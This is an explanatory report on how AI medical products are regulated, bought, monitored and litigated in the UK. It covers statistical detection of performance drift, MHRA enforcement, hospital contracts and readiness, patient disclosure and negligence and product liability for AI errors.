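Patients and professionals can report incidents through the Yellow Card scheme, while manufacturers must report them through a separate route. According to HTN, respondents to the call for evidence complained of underreporting, inconsistent reports and low awareness of the scheme. Commissioners had also discussed giving better feedback to people who report incidents.

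A simpler form and more publicity would probably produce more reports, but reports about AI products would be much more useful if they also recorded details such as the software version, the date, the equipment that produced the input and what the clinician did with the result. Without the version number, the MHRA could not tell whether ten reports about a program came from an update or from faults present since launch. Clinicians may not know the number, so manufacturers could display it beside each result or fill it in on the form automatically.

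According to *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, the Commission's proposed public search of safety information would build on the MHRA's interactive profiles of suspected side effects of medicines. Incident counts would need careful presentation because a program that reads a million scans a year may have more reported incidents than one that reads a thousand, even if it is much safer. Publishing the amount of use beside the incidents would help, but a product used in a hospital that encourages reporting could still look worse than one whose users never report anything.

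### A worked example of performance drift

Suppose a hospital's program reads 20,000 scans a year, of which 200 show cancer. If its sensitivity, the share of cancers it finds, falls from 90% to 85%, it will miss 30 cancers a year instead of 20.

The number of misses would vary from year to year even if the program did not change. If each cancer is treated as independent, the standard deviation (a measure of the usual variation) is √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.2. Ten extra misses in a year are about 2.4 standard deviations, which would suggest a real fall in performance. In one month, the expected number of misses would rise only from about 1.7 to 2.5, or 0.7 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

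| Data | Cancers | Expected misses at 90% | Expected misses at 85% | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, one month | 17 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| One hospital, one year | 200 | 20 | 30 | 2.4 |
| Ten hospitals, one month | 167 | 17 | 25 | 2.2 |
| Ten hospitals, one year | 2,000 | 200 | 300 | 7.5 |

#### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the manufacturer investigates if the program misses 29 or more cancers in a year. If sensitivity is still 90%, this would cause a false alarm in about 3% of years. If sensitivity has fallen to 85%, it would trigger an investigation in only about 60% of years. Lowering the threshold to 25 would detect the fall in about 86% of years, but would cause a false alarm in roughly one year in seven if sensitivity is still 90%.

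The right threshold depends on what happens when it is crossed. A low threshold makes sense if crossing it only leads a radiologist to review some scans. If crossing it automatically switches off a program the hospital depends on, a higher threshold may be safer. A plan could have both, with a low threshold for investigation and a high one for rollback.

Checking more often does not solve the problem by itself. If the manufacturer investigated whenever the hospital had five or more misses in a month, a program working normally would still trigger at least one false alarm in nearly one year out of four.

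#### Pooling data across hospitals

By pooling their data, ten similar hospitals could detect the fall in about a month, almost as reliably as one hospital could in a year. This is a strong reason to share data, but only if the program has declined at every hospital. If sensitivity fell to 85% at one of the ten, the yearly total of missed cases would rise from 200 to 210, which is well within normal variation. The manufacturer therefore needs to check each hospital's results as well as the total, and investigate any hospital that differs markedly from the others.

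Frequent updates reduce the benefit of pooling. If the manufacturer released four versions a year, a single hospital would see only about 50 cancers per version. The difference between 90% and 85% would be about 1.2 standard deviations, and the manufacturer might replace a version before anyone knew whether it was worse. A change control plan that allows fast updates needs either data from many hospitals or a demanding test before each release.

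#### Checking groups of patients

An overall figure can also hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose 20 of the hospital's 200 cancers occur in patients from one ethnic group, and sensitivity in that group falls from 90% to 70%. The program would miss six of their cancers a year instead of two, but the hospital's total number of missed cancers would rise only from 20 to 24, an increase of less than one standard deviation. Separate figures for the group would make the drop easier to detect, though with so few cases the manufacturer would still want results from other hospitals.

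Rare diseases make this harder still. Another product at the MHRA's workshop, Eye2Gene, analyses eye scans to help identify inherited retinal disease. Each hospital has few such patients, and the genetic results that could confirm the program's answers may take a long time to arrive. Delegates agreed that manufacturers should design their monitoring before launch, including which signals to watch.

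#### Delayed diagnoses

The example so far assumes that the hospital knows about every missed cancer by the end of the year, but some patients will not return until they have symptoms. Suppose sensitivity has fallen to 85% and only half of the 30 missed cancers have come to light. The hospital would count 170 cancers found and 15 missed and calculate a sensitivity of 92%, so the program would appear to have improved.

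The hospital could avoid this error by giving each group of patients the same follow-up before comparing them. For example, it might compare this year's scans with last year's, assessing each set after 12 months of follow-up. This is fairer but slow, so in the meantime the manufacturer can watch for changes in image quality, in the number of scans the program marks and in how often radiologists disagree with it. These changes cannot prove that sensitivity has fallen, but they can help the manufacturer decide what to investigate.

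### Enforcement and financial penalties

The MHRA can already issue notices under the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 that require a company to provide information, order it to comply with the 2002 Regulations, restrict a device for safety reasons or suspend its supply. Failing to comply with a notice is an offence, as is breaching many of the duties in the Regulations. A court can impose a fine or a prison sentence.

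These powers suit a clear breach, such as refusing to withdraw a dangerous product. They work less well for a manufacturer that sends poor surveillance reports six weeks late. Prosecution would be slow and expensive, but repeated warnings might achieve nothing. The financial penalties the Commission recommended could provide an option between the two.

The 2021 Act already provides for monetary penalties as an alternative to prosecution. To impose one, the authorities must be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that the company committed an offence. Ministers can fill in details of that system through regulations, but a system that went further, for example by allowing penalties on a lower standard of proof, would probably need a new Act.

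A penalty for failing to send regular performance reports would also need a legal duty to send them. The MHRA could not create that duty through its guidance on updates, but ministers could do so by amending the 2002 Regulations. *The Medical Devices (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2025* are an example of the procedure. The health secretary consulted the public and laid a draft before Parliament for approval by both Houses.

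The design of the penalties will affect how honestly companies monitor their products. A manufacturer that checks its product's accuracy carefully will find more problems than one that hardly checks, so if the MHRA fined companies for every decline in accuracy they reported, it would punish the careful ones. Penalties for hiding a decline, failing to monitor or ignoring a known risk would give companies a better reason to monitor their products carefully.

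### The burden on small firms

The main objection to more reporting is that its costs fall hardest on small companies. Much of the cost is fixed, because a company needs secure data systems, statistical expertise and somebody to write the reports whether it has three customers or a hundred. If this cost £100,000 a year, a company supplying 100 hospitals would pay £1,000 for each, while one supplying three would pay over £33,000. Some small companies might sell to larger ones or leave the market.

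Official evidence on the cost is limited. The MHRA's *Pre-market medical devices regulation stakeholder impact survey* covered the likely costs and benefits of the draft amendment, but only for requirements before sale, and it closed before the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended more performance reports. Some problems may not need new reports. In its summary of the call for evidence, the Commission accepted that governance, oversight or training might address some issues better than national regulation.

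Even so, the case for requiring small companies to keep collecting evidence is stronger. Ten extra missed cancers do the same harm whether the program's manufacturer has five employees or 5,000. A small company's product may also have had less testing before launch, so an exemption would often remove checks on the products with the least evidence.

The MHRA could reduce the burden without an exemption. Standard forms and worked examples would help, and workshop delegates requested both for change control plans. Hospitals could also supply results in a common format, so that companies would not have to build a separate connection to each hospital.

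Reports could be due after a set number of confirmed cases instead of on fixed dates. As the worked example shows, monthly accuracy figures from one hospital would mostly reflect chance variation, so a small company would pay for numbers that nobody could use. If reports were due after every 200 confirmed cancers, a company supplying one such hospital would report once a year, and a company supplying ten would report about every five weeks. Products for rare diseases might never reach that number, so their makers would need to report at least once a year. Companies would still have to report serious incidents to the MHRA within the existing time limits.

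## Buying and deploying AI in a hospital or practice

Manufacturers depend on hospitals and GP practices for confirmed diagnoses. These organisations also decide which patients a product covers, who acts on its results and what staff do when it fails. The Commission therefore proposed a shared-responsibility model, which gives each party distinct duties, and the government accepted it. NHS standards already require much of the work, so healthcare providers do not have to wait for the details.

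### Who would hold which duty

HTN lists the parties as manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals, regulators and "system partners", such as the health departments. The table's last column shows accepted recommendations, none of which is law yet.

| Party | Main responsibilities now | What the accepted recommendations would add |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Show that the device is safe, monitor it and report serious incidents | More regular performance reports, and risk controls written into contracts |
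| Healthcare provider | Manage the clinical risks of the software it uses and protect patients' data | An assessment of its readiness for each product, and sharing its methods with other providers |
| Health professional | Exercise clinical judgement and meet professional standards | Better training, clearer information about each tool and easier ways to give feedback |
| Regulators | Enforce device law (the MHRA) and inspect care (in England, the Care Quality Commission) | MHRA guidance for manufacturers on how people use AI products, and more public safety information |
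| Health departments | Set policy for the health service | A readiness toolbox, and work on redress for patients |

Professionals would gain more support than duties. The Commission recognised that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame when AI goes wrong. Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing claims and complaints, agreed that professionals should not answer for risks they cannot realistically manage. For example, a GP can check an AI-written summary against the consultation that has just ended, but cannot tell that the AI tool's latest version omits drug allergies more often than the previous one, because the pattern appears only across thousands of consultations.

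England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body also supported the model. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, said that managing AI safety "is not the responsibility of any one organisation" and welcomed the Commission's call for clear lines of accountability. Shared responsibility needs clear accountability because each organisation may otherwise assume that another is carrying out the duty. A board can reduce this risk by naming, for each AI product, one executive who answers for it and one clinician who can have it switched off.

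### Checking the product

The procurement team should first compare the product's intended purpose with the planned use. The supplier should provide the instructions for use, the device class, proof of MHRA registration and, for Class IIa or above, the certificate. If the intended purpose covers only adults, the hospital cannot rely on that certificate in its children's ward. Most self-declared Class I products have no certificate, so the buyer may be the first outsider to examine the evidence.

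Buyers can reasonably ask suppliers for evidence about bias and the risk of poor performance in new settings. In March 2025, HTN reported the government's view that the 2002 Regulations already cover both risks and that manufacturers must document how they meet the requirements. A supplier with no evidence on either risk may not be complying with current law.

Two clinical safety standards for health IT also apply in England. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that deploys the system. Each requires a clinical safety officer, who must be a suitably trained registered clinician. Each also requires a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and the controls in place, and a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. A hospital cannot rely on the supplier's DCB0129 documents alone, because they cover the product and not the hospital's use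 of it. For example, if urgent results go to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends, the hospital needs to record that hazard in its own log.

The 2018 editions are version 4.2 of DCB0129 and version 3.2 of DCB0160. NHS England can replace them, so a tender should cite the versions NHS England lists as current when the tender goes out.

NHS buyers also use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), a questionnaire on clinical safety, data protection, technical security, compatibility with other systems, and ease of use. NHS England's *A-Z resources* records a provisional review of DTAC, intended to make it more efficient and effective. A supplier may therefore offer a completed older version of the form, and the buyer should insist on the current one. Because the supplier fills in the form, the hospital has to check the answers. The hospital will usually also need its own data protection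 impact assessment before it lets a supplier process patient records.

The clinical safety standards are especially useful for products outside device law. A transcription tool that the MHRA does not regulate as a medical device is still health IT, so the hospital needs a hazard log for it. This requirement only partly addresses the objections doctors raised to the MHRA's guidance on AI scribes, because the clinical safety officer still has to find out how often the tool makes mistakes.

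### Assessing the organisation's readiness

A well-tested product can still fail in a hospital that is not ready for it. *Shaping Safer AI Adoption* (Webb, 2026) describes a project on this problem that NHS England and the Health Foundation commissioned. The project team distinguishes between an organisation's readiness to decide, meaning that it understands a product's likely local benefits and harms, and its readiness to put the product into practice safely. A trust may be ready to decide but not to deploy if, for example, it has an excellent business case but no one to train the night staff.

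The provider should check that the program can read its images or records, and that somebody can later link each result to the patient's confirmed diagnosis. Equipment may be a more basic problem. The King's Fund, a health think tank, reported that NHS providers' connectivity was inadequate in 2023 and still fell short of daily demands. One digital lead described their trust's wi-fi as "dreadful". Even an accurate program will be unreliable in such a hospital if it runs on a remote server.

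The provider also needs a clinician with protected time for the project and an analyst who can count the errors. Its governance arrangements should specify which committee approves the product, who reads the performance figures and who can act on them overnight.

Many doctors doubt that the NHS has all this in place. Kinderlerer (2026), digital health clinical lead at the Royal College of Physicians, described a June 2025 survey of the college's members and fellows. Seven in ten supported widespread use of AI, but they had a markedly low opinion of their institutions' readiness. The survey covered one college at one point in time, so it is better evidence of doctors' concerns than of the state of any particular hospital.

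New rules would not by themselves fix these weaknesses. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, argues that regulation can require transparency or responsibility, but that practices on wards and in clinics will influence how AI becomes part of care. Those practices need local knowledge, technical capability and professional judgement. The article presents no data, but its argument is convincing, because a legal duty to monitor accuracy would achieve little in a trust where nobody could calculate it.

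Small providers can get some of this capability from partners. The King's Fund describes partnerships in which organisations with larger technical teams test products and share what they learn. An innovation board monitors the pilots and recommends successful products to the other members. A GP practice could take much of its evidence from such a partnership, but it would still have to check that the product worked with its own record system and staff.

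#### The readiness toolbox and the repository

The health departments have yet to produce the AI readiness toolbox, which is meant to help providers assess their readiness and set up risk controls and governance.

The AI Readiness Project's two draft documents are the nearest substitute. The AI Readiness Assurance Framework helps a provider decide whether to adopt a technology. It covers harms including those to services, finances and the workforce, and sets out controls such as defining the problem properly and evaluating the results. Once a provider has chosen a tool, the AI Readiness Checklist helps it identify possible harms, list existing controls and fill the gaps. The project team was collecting comments until the end of May 2026, before preparing final versions. Webb wrote four months before the Commission reported and does not present either document as an official toolbox. A board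 can use them as working drafts, but completing the checklist would not show that the provider had met a national standard.

NHS England already has an *AI knowledge repository*. It offers training resources, case studies from a 2020–2025 government programme, and a 12,500-member network for people interested in healthcare AI. NHS England warns that the content may be out of date and may not reflect official policy.

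The Commission envisaged more of a two-way exchange between providers. The most useful entries would probably be about failures, such as a program that a hospital switched off after a month. Hospitals and suppliers have reasons not to disclose failures, so the health departments may need to ask for them specifically.

### Testing the product on local patients

Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI products in the NHS, said in *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* that a system's performance can change once it is in routine use. He has a commercial interest in monitoring, but the point is sound. Testing the system locally before launch gives the hospital a baseline for later results.

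Suppose a hospital wants a program to flag chest X-rays that may show cancer or another serious condition, so that radiologists read those first. AI products for chest imaging are already common in England, partly because of a £21 million NHS England fund launched in 2023.

The hospital could run the program on 2,000 new X-rays and hide the results from its radiologists. If one patient in 100 had cancer, the test would include about 20 cancers. If the program marked 18 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%, too wide a range to support a decision. Past X-rays from 200 patients with confirmed cancer would work better. If the program marked 180 of these, the range would narrow to about 85% to 93%. The hospital should first check that the manufacturer did not train the program on the same images.

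The hidden test on new X-rays is still worth running because it shows what share of ordinary X-rays the program marks, which determines how long the other patients wait. Suppose radiologists read 1,000 chest X-rays a week and the average wait is seven days. If the program marks 200 of them and radiologists read those within a day, the average wait for the other 800 rises to 8.5 days, because the number of radiologists hasn't changed. If it marks 500, the others wait an average of 13 days.

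If the program marked 200 X-rays and detected 90% of cancers, patients with cancer would wait 1.75 days on average instead of seven, so it could well be worth buying. But the one in ten whose cancer it missed would wait longer than before. The hospital should set a maximum wait for unmarked X-rays before launch to limit the harm to those patients.

### Writing the contract

The Commission wants contracts to record each side's risk controls so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", as HTN quotes it. If nobody has agreed who checks a new version of the AI, in practice the job falls to whoever is on duty when it arrives.

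Contracts can also fill gaps in device law. The law requires a manufacturer to monitor its product, but it does not entitle the manufacturer to a hospital's diagnoses or generally require it to send each hospital routine accuracy figures. A contract can provide for both. It cannot remove a legal duty, though, so a manufacturer would still have to report serious incidents to the MHRA even if the contract gave that job to the hospital.

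The table shows how a contract for the chest X-ray program might divide the work. It is an illustration, not legal advice, and the time limits are invented.

| Subject | Manufacturer | Hospital | What can go wrong if the contract omits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update notices | Gives 30 days' notice of updates that could change which X-rays the program marks, or less for urgent security fixes | Repeats its local test and accepts or postpones the update | The program marks twice as many X-rays one Monday, and nobody knows why |
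| Performance data | Sends accuracy figures every quarter, by version and patient group | Supplies confirmed diagnoses in an agreed format | Neither side can calculate the program's accuracy |
| Incident reporting | Investigates, and reports serious incidents to the MHRA | Tells the manufacturer within one working day and keeps the image and version number | A fault in the program looks like one radiologist's mistake |
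| Downtime | Alerts the hospital within 15 minutes if the program stops | Goes back to its previous way of ordering the queue | Staff treat X-rays as low priority when the program never analysed them |
| Training | Explains the program's known weaknesses and revises the material for each version | Trains all users, including temporary staff, before they get access | A locum takes an unmarked X-ray to be a normal one |
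| Withdrawal | Stops charging, and hands over past results and logs | Names the people who can switch the program off | The hospital keeps a doubtful product because leaving is expensive |

Radiologists can easily overlook downtime because they may see the same queue of unmarked X-rays whether the prioritisation program is working or has failed. The hospital could ask the manufacturer to label each image "analysed" or "not analysed", which would protect patients better than a promise to send an email about downtime.

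Hospitals should also check contracts for confidentiality clauses that would stop them sharing test results with other providers, since such clauses would undermine the repository. A GP practice has little power to negotiate these terms with a national supplier, but an NHS body that buys for many practices could negotiate once for all of them.

### Training staff and the limits of human review

Users need to learn how to operate a program and when it is likely to be wrong. For the chest X-ray program, they should know which diseases it is not designed to detect and which groups of patients were rare in its test data. They also need to know how to report a problem, including through the Yellow Card scheme.

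Training can only partly make up for a badly designed screen. If approving a result takes one click and checking it takes five, busy staff will tend to approve it without checking it. HSSIB welcomed a recommendation that the MHRA give manufacturers guidance on taking human factors into account during development, design and testing. Human factors are the ways people's abilities, habits and working conditions affect how they use equipment.

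HLTH (2026), a health technology events company, published a scene in which a doctor approves an AI system's prescribing actions too quickly to check them properly. The system presents 41 actions, each with a green confidence marker and an "Approve" button, and its reasoning is two clicks away. It has been right almost every time for six months. The doctor clears the list in under four minutes, less than six seconds per action, and approves a dose of a blood-thinning drug that the system based on an outdated patient weight. Spending two minutes on each action would have taken 82 minutes. The scene appears to be invented, so it is not evidence of how often this happens.

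*AI Governance in Health Care*, a briefing from the American law firm Baker Donelson, also says that clinicians who trust automated systems too much often fail to notice or correct the systems' errors. The briefing summarises other people's work, but its account fits the AI Airlock's finding that people check a system differently once it has proved reliable. ai@cam warned that a "human in the loop" can become a superficial safeguard, leaving a person nominally responsible for a decision the system has in practice already made.

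Human review also leaves a gap when a program prioritises X-rays. A radiologist eventually reads every image and makes each diagnosis, but no one reviews the order of the queue. If the program ranks a patient with an aggressive cancer too low, the delay may harm them.

The hospital could have a radiologist promptly read a random sample of unmarked X-rays each week. It could also hide the program's mark until the radiologist has recorded a first opinion, and track how often the two disagree. If disagreement falls almost to zero, the program may have become very good, or the radiologists may have stopped checking it. The random sample can help show which. If staff lack time to review results properly, the clinical safety officer should not count their review as a control in the hazard log.

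### What to tell patients

Patients told the Commission that they want to know when AI plays a part in their care. The Commission recommended keeping them informed in a proportionate way, and in October the MHRA announced new commitments to do so. Providers do not yet have standard national wording or a list of AI uses they must disclose. But data protection law already requires them to be open about how they use personal data, so a provider that tells patients nothing is already taking a legal risk.

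A proportionate approach would probably depend on how much the AI affects the patient and how much of its output a clinician checks. For the chest X-ray program, it may be enough to add a few lines to the appointment letter, explaining that software helps decide which X-rays the hospital reads first, that a radiologist reads every one, and whom to contact with questions. Patients should get a spoken explanation of an AI scribe, and a chance to object, before it is turned on. If a program's result could rule out further tests, the clinician should discuss it with the patient individually.

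A hospital that offers a choice should explain the consequences. A patient who opts out of the X-ray program might wait longer, because radiologists would read the marked images first. The hospital could avoid this by having staff prioritise that patient's X-rays by hand.

There is a reasonable case against telling patients about every use, since they may stop reading if each letter lists a dozen background programs. Providers could keep a full public list online and use letters and conversations to tell patients about the products that affect their diagnosis, treatment or wait. HSSIB thinks patients and professionals must also have easy ways to raise concerns and be able to influence governance, which might mean giving patients a place on the committee that approves AI products.

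What the provider tells patients has to be true in practice. Henrietta Hughes said that patients want AI to support clinicians, not replace them. A notice promising that "a doctor checks every result" would mislead patients if the doctor had only six seconds for each.

### Monitoring the product and stopping it

Before launch, the hospital should decide what to measure, how often, and which results would make it stop using the AI. A single hospital may need a year of confirmed diagnoses to detect a moderate fall in accuracy, so it also needs measures that can reveal a problem sooner.

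Staff could check every week what share of images the X-ray program marks, how long the unmarked ones wait and how often the program fails. If the share rose from 20% to 30% after the hospital installed new scanners, the average wait for unmarked X-rays would rise from 8.5 to about 9.6 days. The hospital could see this within a week or two, long before it knew whether the program was missing more cancers. Every quarter, the hospital could count the cancers found among unmarked X-rays and compare the results across patient groups.

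Scribes are harder to monitor because an omission leaves no trace in the record. A practice could ask clinicians to compare a few summaries a month with the transcripts, if the supplier keeps transcripts and patients have been told. HSSIB has begun investigating ambient voice technology in hospitals and considers its implications for patient safety not fully understood. Clinical safety officers should be ready to revise their hazard logs when HSSIB reports.

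A hospital should also rehearse switching the program off, because stopping it does not undo its effects. In the example, about 970 unmarked X-rays would be waiting at any one time. If the hospital stopped the program because it was missing cancers, some of those X-rays might show cancers that nobody had looked for yet. Radiologists would need a plan for reading the backlog, perhaps starting with the patients whose doctors had reported the most worrying symptoms, and the hospital would need to find extra staff time that week.

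## Who answers when AI harms a patient

A patient harmed by AI in England and Wales has to claim against a person or an organisation, because the law does not treat an AI system as a person who can be sued. The patient usually has to prove negligence. In some cases the patient can instead use the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. The government's acceptance of the Commission's recommendations did not change either route.

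Very few cases about harm from AI have reached the courts. The fullest guide to how judges might decide them is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. The Taskforce is a group of lawyers chaired by the Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. It published the final version on 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The statement's main conclusion is that existing law can deal with these harms. It does not bind any court, but Mills & Reeve expects it to be highly influential (*FutureProof*, 2026).

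### Negligence by clinicians and hospitals

To win a negligence claim, a patient must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused them harm. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. Clinicians clearly owe their patients a duty, so most disputes are about breach and causation.

The test for breach comes from the 1957 case *Bolam*, under which a clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what they did. *Bolitho*, decided 40 years later, added that the opinion must withstand logical analysis. In *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), which applies the taskforce's statement to healthcare, Clyde & Co expects *Bolam* to remain central.

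Under that test, a clinician could be negligent for relying on a tool they did not understand or for failing to check its output properly. They could also be negligent for not using AI. The Taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who does not use a system that is highly effective at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost. If such systems become standard, a doctor may need as good a reason to reject a system's answer as to accept it.

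An NHS trust is vicariously liable for its employees, so it pays if one of them uses AI negligently. It cannot be vicariously liable for the AI itself, because vicarious liability requires a wrong by another person. But a hospital also owes its patients a non-delegable duty, which it cannot pass to a supplier. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) gives the Taskforce's example of a trust that buys a defective diagnostic tool and cannot escape liability by blaming the developer.

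Lawyers describe the reach of this duty differently. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) says that an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. Clyde & Co expects a defendant to argue that the claim fails if the clinician reasonably relied on a wrong output. Both can be right, because a non-delegable duty is normally a duty to ensure that whoever does the work takes reasonable care. On that view, the trust is liable if the developer was careless, but not if the tool failed even though everyone took care, in which case the patient has no negligence claim against anyone.

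### Strict liability for defective products

Under the 1987 Act, the patient has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was at fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect.

It is unclear whether software alone counts as a product under the Act. Mills & Reeve reports the Taskforce's view that pure software and AI supplied as a service will probably fall outside it, because courts are unlikely to treat them as "goods". Software built into a physical product can count, according to Legal 500, a legal directory. Clyde & Co suggests that the Act might therefore cover an X-ray machine with embedded AI but not a chatbot that a clinician consults. A patient's rights could depend on whether the hospital bought a model inside a machine or as an online subscription, regardless of how dangerous the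 model is.

Some lawyers think the courts could take a broader view of when software counts as goods. The traditional position rests on cases such as *St Albans v ICL*, which treated software as goods only when it came on something physical, such as a disk. An article from Outer Temple Chambers argues that a later European ruling, *The Software Incubator*, shifted the law. That ruling concerned the rights of commercial agents, not injured consumers, so relying on it would be very risky for a patient with no other claim.

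The law is similar in Scotland, where the 1987 Act also applies. Under *Hunter v Hanley* (1955), Scottish courts judge medical negligence by whether any doctor of ordinary skill, taking ordinary care, would have acted the same way.

Northern Ireland has its own version of the product liability rules, which may soon differ more from those in Great Britain. A new EU directive expressly includes software and AI as products, and Legal 500 notes that Northern Ireland may implement it under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement on trade there. A patient in Belfast could then have a strict liability claim over stand-alone software that a patient in Bristol would not have.

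### Why opaque and changing software makes proof harder

If a competent doctor would have seen a tumour on a scan, the patient can prove negligence without knowing why the program missed it. Opacity matters much more when the claim depends on a fault in the program.

A developer may be unable to explain how a trained model reaches its answers. According to Mandagere, the Taskforce expects courts to look instead at the developer's training data and how the developer tested the results. A claim may still fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure very hard to predict. That could reward developers for building unpredictable systems, although a court might decide that releasing one without thorough testing was careless.

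A single error also proves little, since a program misses some fractures even when it works as intended. To show that the program was faulty, a patient would need figures on many other patients, which the manufacturer and the hospitals hold.

Updates are a further problem because the version that analysed the patient's scan may no longer exist when the claim begins. If the manufacturer has kept that version, experts can run the scan through it again. A product built on a large language model may give a different answer each time, so they would need to repeat the test. If it made the same mistake in 80 of 100 attempts, that would be useful evidence, but only if the experts had the version, instructions and settings used for the patient.

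Missing records can help the claimant. In *Keefe* (2010), an employer had failed to measure the noise on its ships, and the Court of Appeal held that judges should treat a claimant's evidence generously when the defendant's breach has made the facts hard to prove. The Taskforce thinks courts could take the same approach when a developer did not record certain inputs it should have recorded.

Causation can be difficult to prove even with good records. The patient normally has to show that the harm would not have happened but for the breach. When several parties' breaches combine to cause one harm, courts sometimes relax this rule and require proof only that each breach made a material contribution. The Taskforce sees no objection in principle to applying this approach to AI. It also suggests that AI's "black box" nature might lead judges to draw on *Fairchild* (2002), in which the House of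 Lords accepted as sufficient proof that an employer had materially increased the risk of an asbestos-related cancer. Judges have since kept that exception narrow, so a patient would be unwise to depend on it.

### A missed fracture

Suppose a 68-year-old falls and goes to an emergency department with hip pain. The hospital uses a stand-alone AI program, which finds no fracture on the X-ray. The doctor accepts the result and sends the patient home, but the neck of the thigh bone is cracked. Four days later the bone slips out of place, and the patient needs a hip replacement instead of the screws that might have held it.

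| Claim | What the patient must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, against the hospital | Reasonable care would have found the crack and avoided the replacement | Responsible doctors might also have sent the patient home |
| Negligence, against the manufacturer | The manufacturer owed the patient a duty and was careless in designing, testing or monitoring the program | The evidence is mostly in the manufacturer's hands |
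| Strict liability, against the manufacturer | The program was a defective product and caused the harm | Stand-alone software is probably not a product |

The claim against the hospital depends first on whether a competent emergency doctor would have seen the crack on the X-ray. If so, the doctor was negligent and the trust is liable, whatever the program reported. If the crack was too faint to see, the patient's experts would look at the other signs. A patient who cannot put any weight on the leg may need a more detailed scan even when the X-ray looks normal, and a doctor who ignored this because of the AI result would be hard to defend.

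The patient must then prove causation. In *Hotson*, a 1987 case that also involved a missed hip fracture, a hospital took five days to diagnose a boy's injury. The House of Lords awarded him nothing for his lasting disability because there was a 75% chance that he would have developed it even with prompt treatment. In the AI case, the patient could receive full compensation for the hip replacement if experts thought that prompt surgery with screws would have succeeded in 70% of similar patients, but would receive nothing for it if they put the figure at 40%.

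According to Mandagere, the Taskforce suggests that a developer may owe a duty if it knew or should have known that its program was likely to make errors that radiologists would find difficult to detect and that would cause harm. A faint crack, which weakens the claim against the hospital, therefore strengthens the claim against the manufacturer. The statement cites a Canadian case, *Hollis v Dow Corning*, as an example of liability split between a doctor and a supplier.

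#### An unreported update

Now suppose the manufacturer had released a new version a week earlier without telling the hospital, and this version missed faint cracks more often. The claim against the manufacturer becomes much stronger, because the patient can point to a specific decision and the lack of warning. The experts should run the X-ray through both versions. If only the new one misses the crack, the update probably caused the error. If both miss it, the update made no difference to this patient, though the MHRA might still penalise the manufacturer for it.

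The doctor's reliance on the program is easier to defend because the program's earlier results had been good. The trust's position is weaker because it may be liable for the manufacturer's carelessness under its non-delegable duty. The trust would also be at fault itself if its staff had noticed a sudden drop in the number of fractures the program found and done nothing.

The update would also complicate a strict liability claim, even if the program came inside an X-ray machine. A claim under the 1987 Act depends on whether the product was defective when the manufacturer supplied it. The manufacturer could argue that the machine was sound on delivery and that the later download was not a product.

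#### An ignored warning

Suppose instead that the manufacturer had warned the hospital that the program often missed faint hip fractures in older patients, and had advised a further scan if symptoms suggested a fracture. If the hospital never passed the warning on to the doctor, the patient would have a strong claim against the hospital trust for that failure, even if the doctor behaved reasonably. If the doctor knew about the warning and disregarded it, the trust would be liable for the doctor's negligence. The patient would still need to show that following the advice would have led to the scan.

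A clear warning helps the manufacturer, but it is not a complete defence. If a manufacturer knew that its product often failed in older patients, a court might think it should have corrected the product or excluded those patients from the intended purpose. A warning on page 60 of a manual would help less than one beside the result.

#### Who finally pays

If the trust and the manufacturer are both liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either. The one that pays can then claim a contribution from the other under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. For example, if the damages were £60,000 and the court held the manufacturer two-thirds responsible, a trust that had paid the patient in full could recover £40,000 from the manufacturer.

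The trust can use the 1978 Act to recover money from the manufacturer only if the patient could have won a claim against the manufacturer in negligence or under the 1987 Act. Otherwise, the trust needs an indemnity in its contract, which is a promise by the manufacturer to cover the loss.

Most patients who sue will probably sue the hospital. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, considers this "far more likely" than a claim against a developer. The hospital is easier to identify, has the patient's records and can pay.

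### What the government accepted on redress

The government accepted the Commission's recommendation that the health department bring together healthcare organisations from all four nations, so that patients have access to redress if their care falls below a reasonable standard. It did not create a compensation scheme or a new right to claim.

As HTN quotes it, the recommendation concerns substandard care, which is close to what negligence law already covers. It does not obviously help a patient whose doctor and hospital both acted reasonably but whose AI result was wrong. That patient has the greatest difficulty under present law, so the department should first ask the organisations it convenes whether they intend to include such cases.

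#### Criticism over product liability

On 10 September, the day the Commission reported, Dr Sarah Townley, deputy medical director at Medical Protection, called it "disappointing" that the Commission had made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law. She argued that clearer liability would protect doctors from taking the blame for software errors and encourage developers to design safer products. Medical Protection had published a report on the same problem in June, *Closing the AI Liability Gap*. New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* describes Medical Protection's warning that clinicians risk bearing all the legal responsibility for a defective system. The health department said it would review the report's recommendations, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*.

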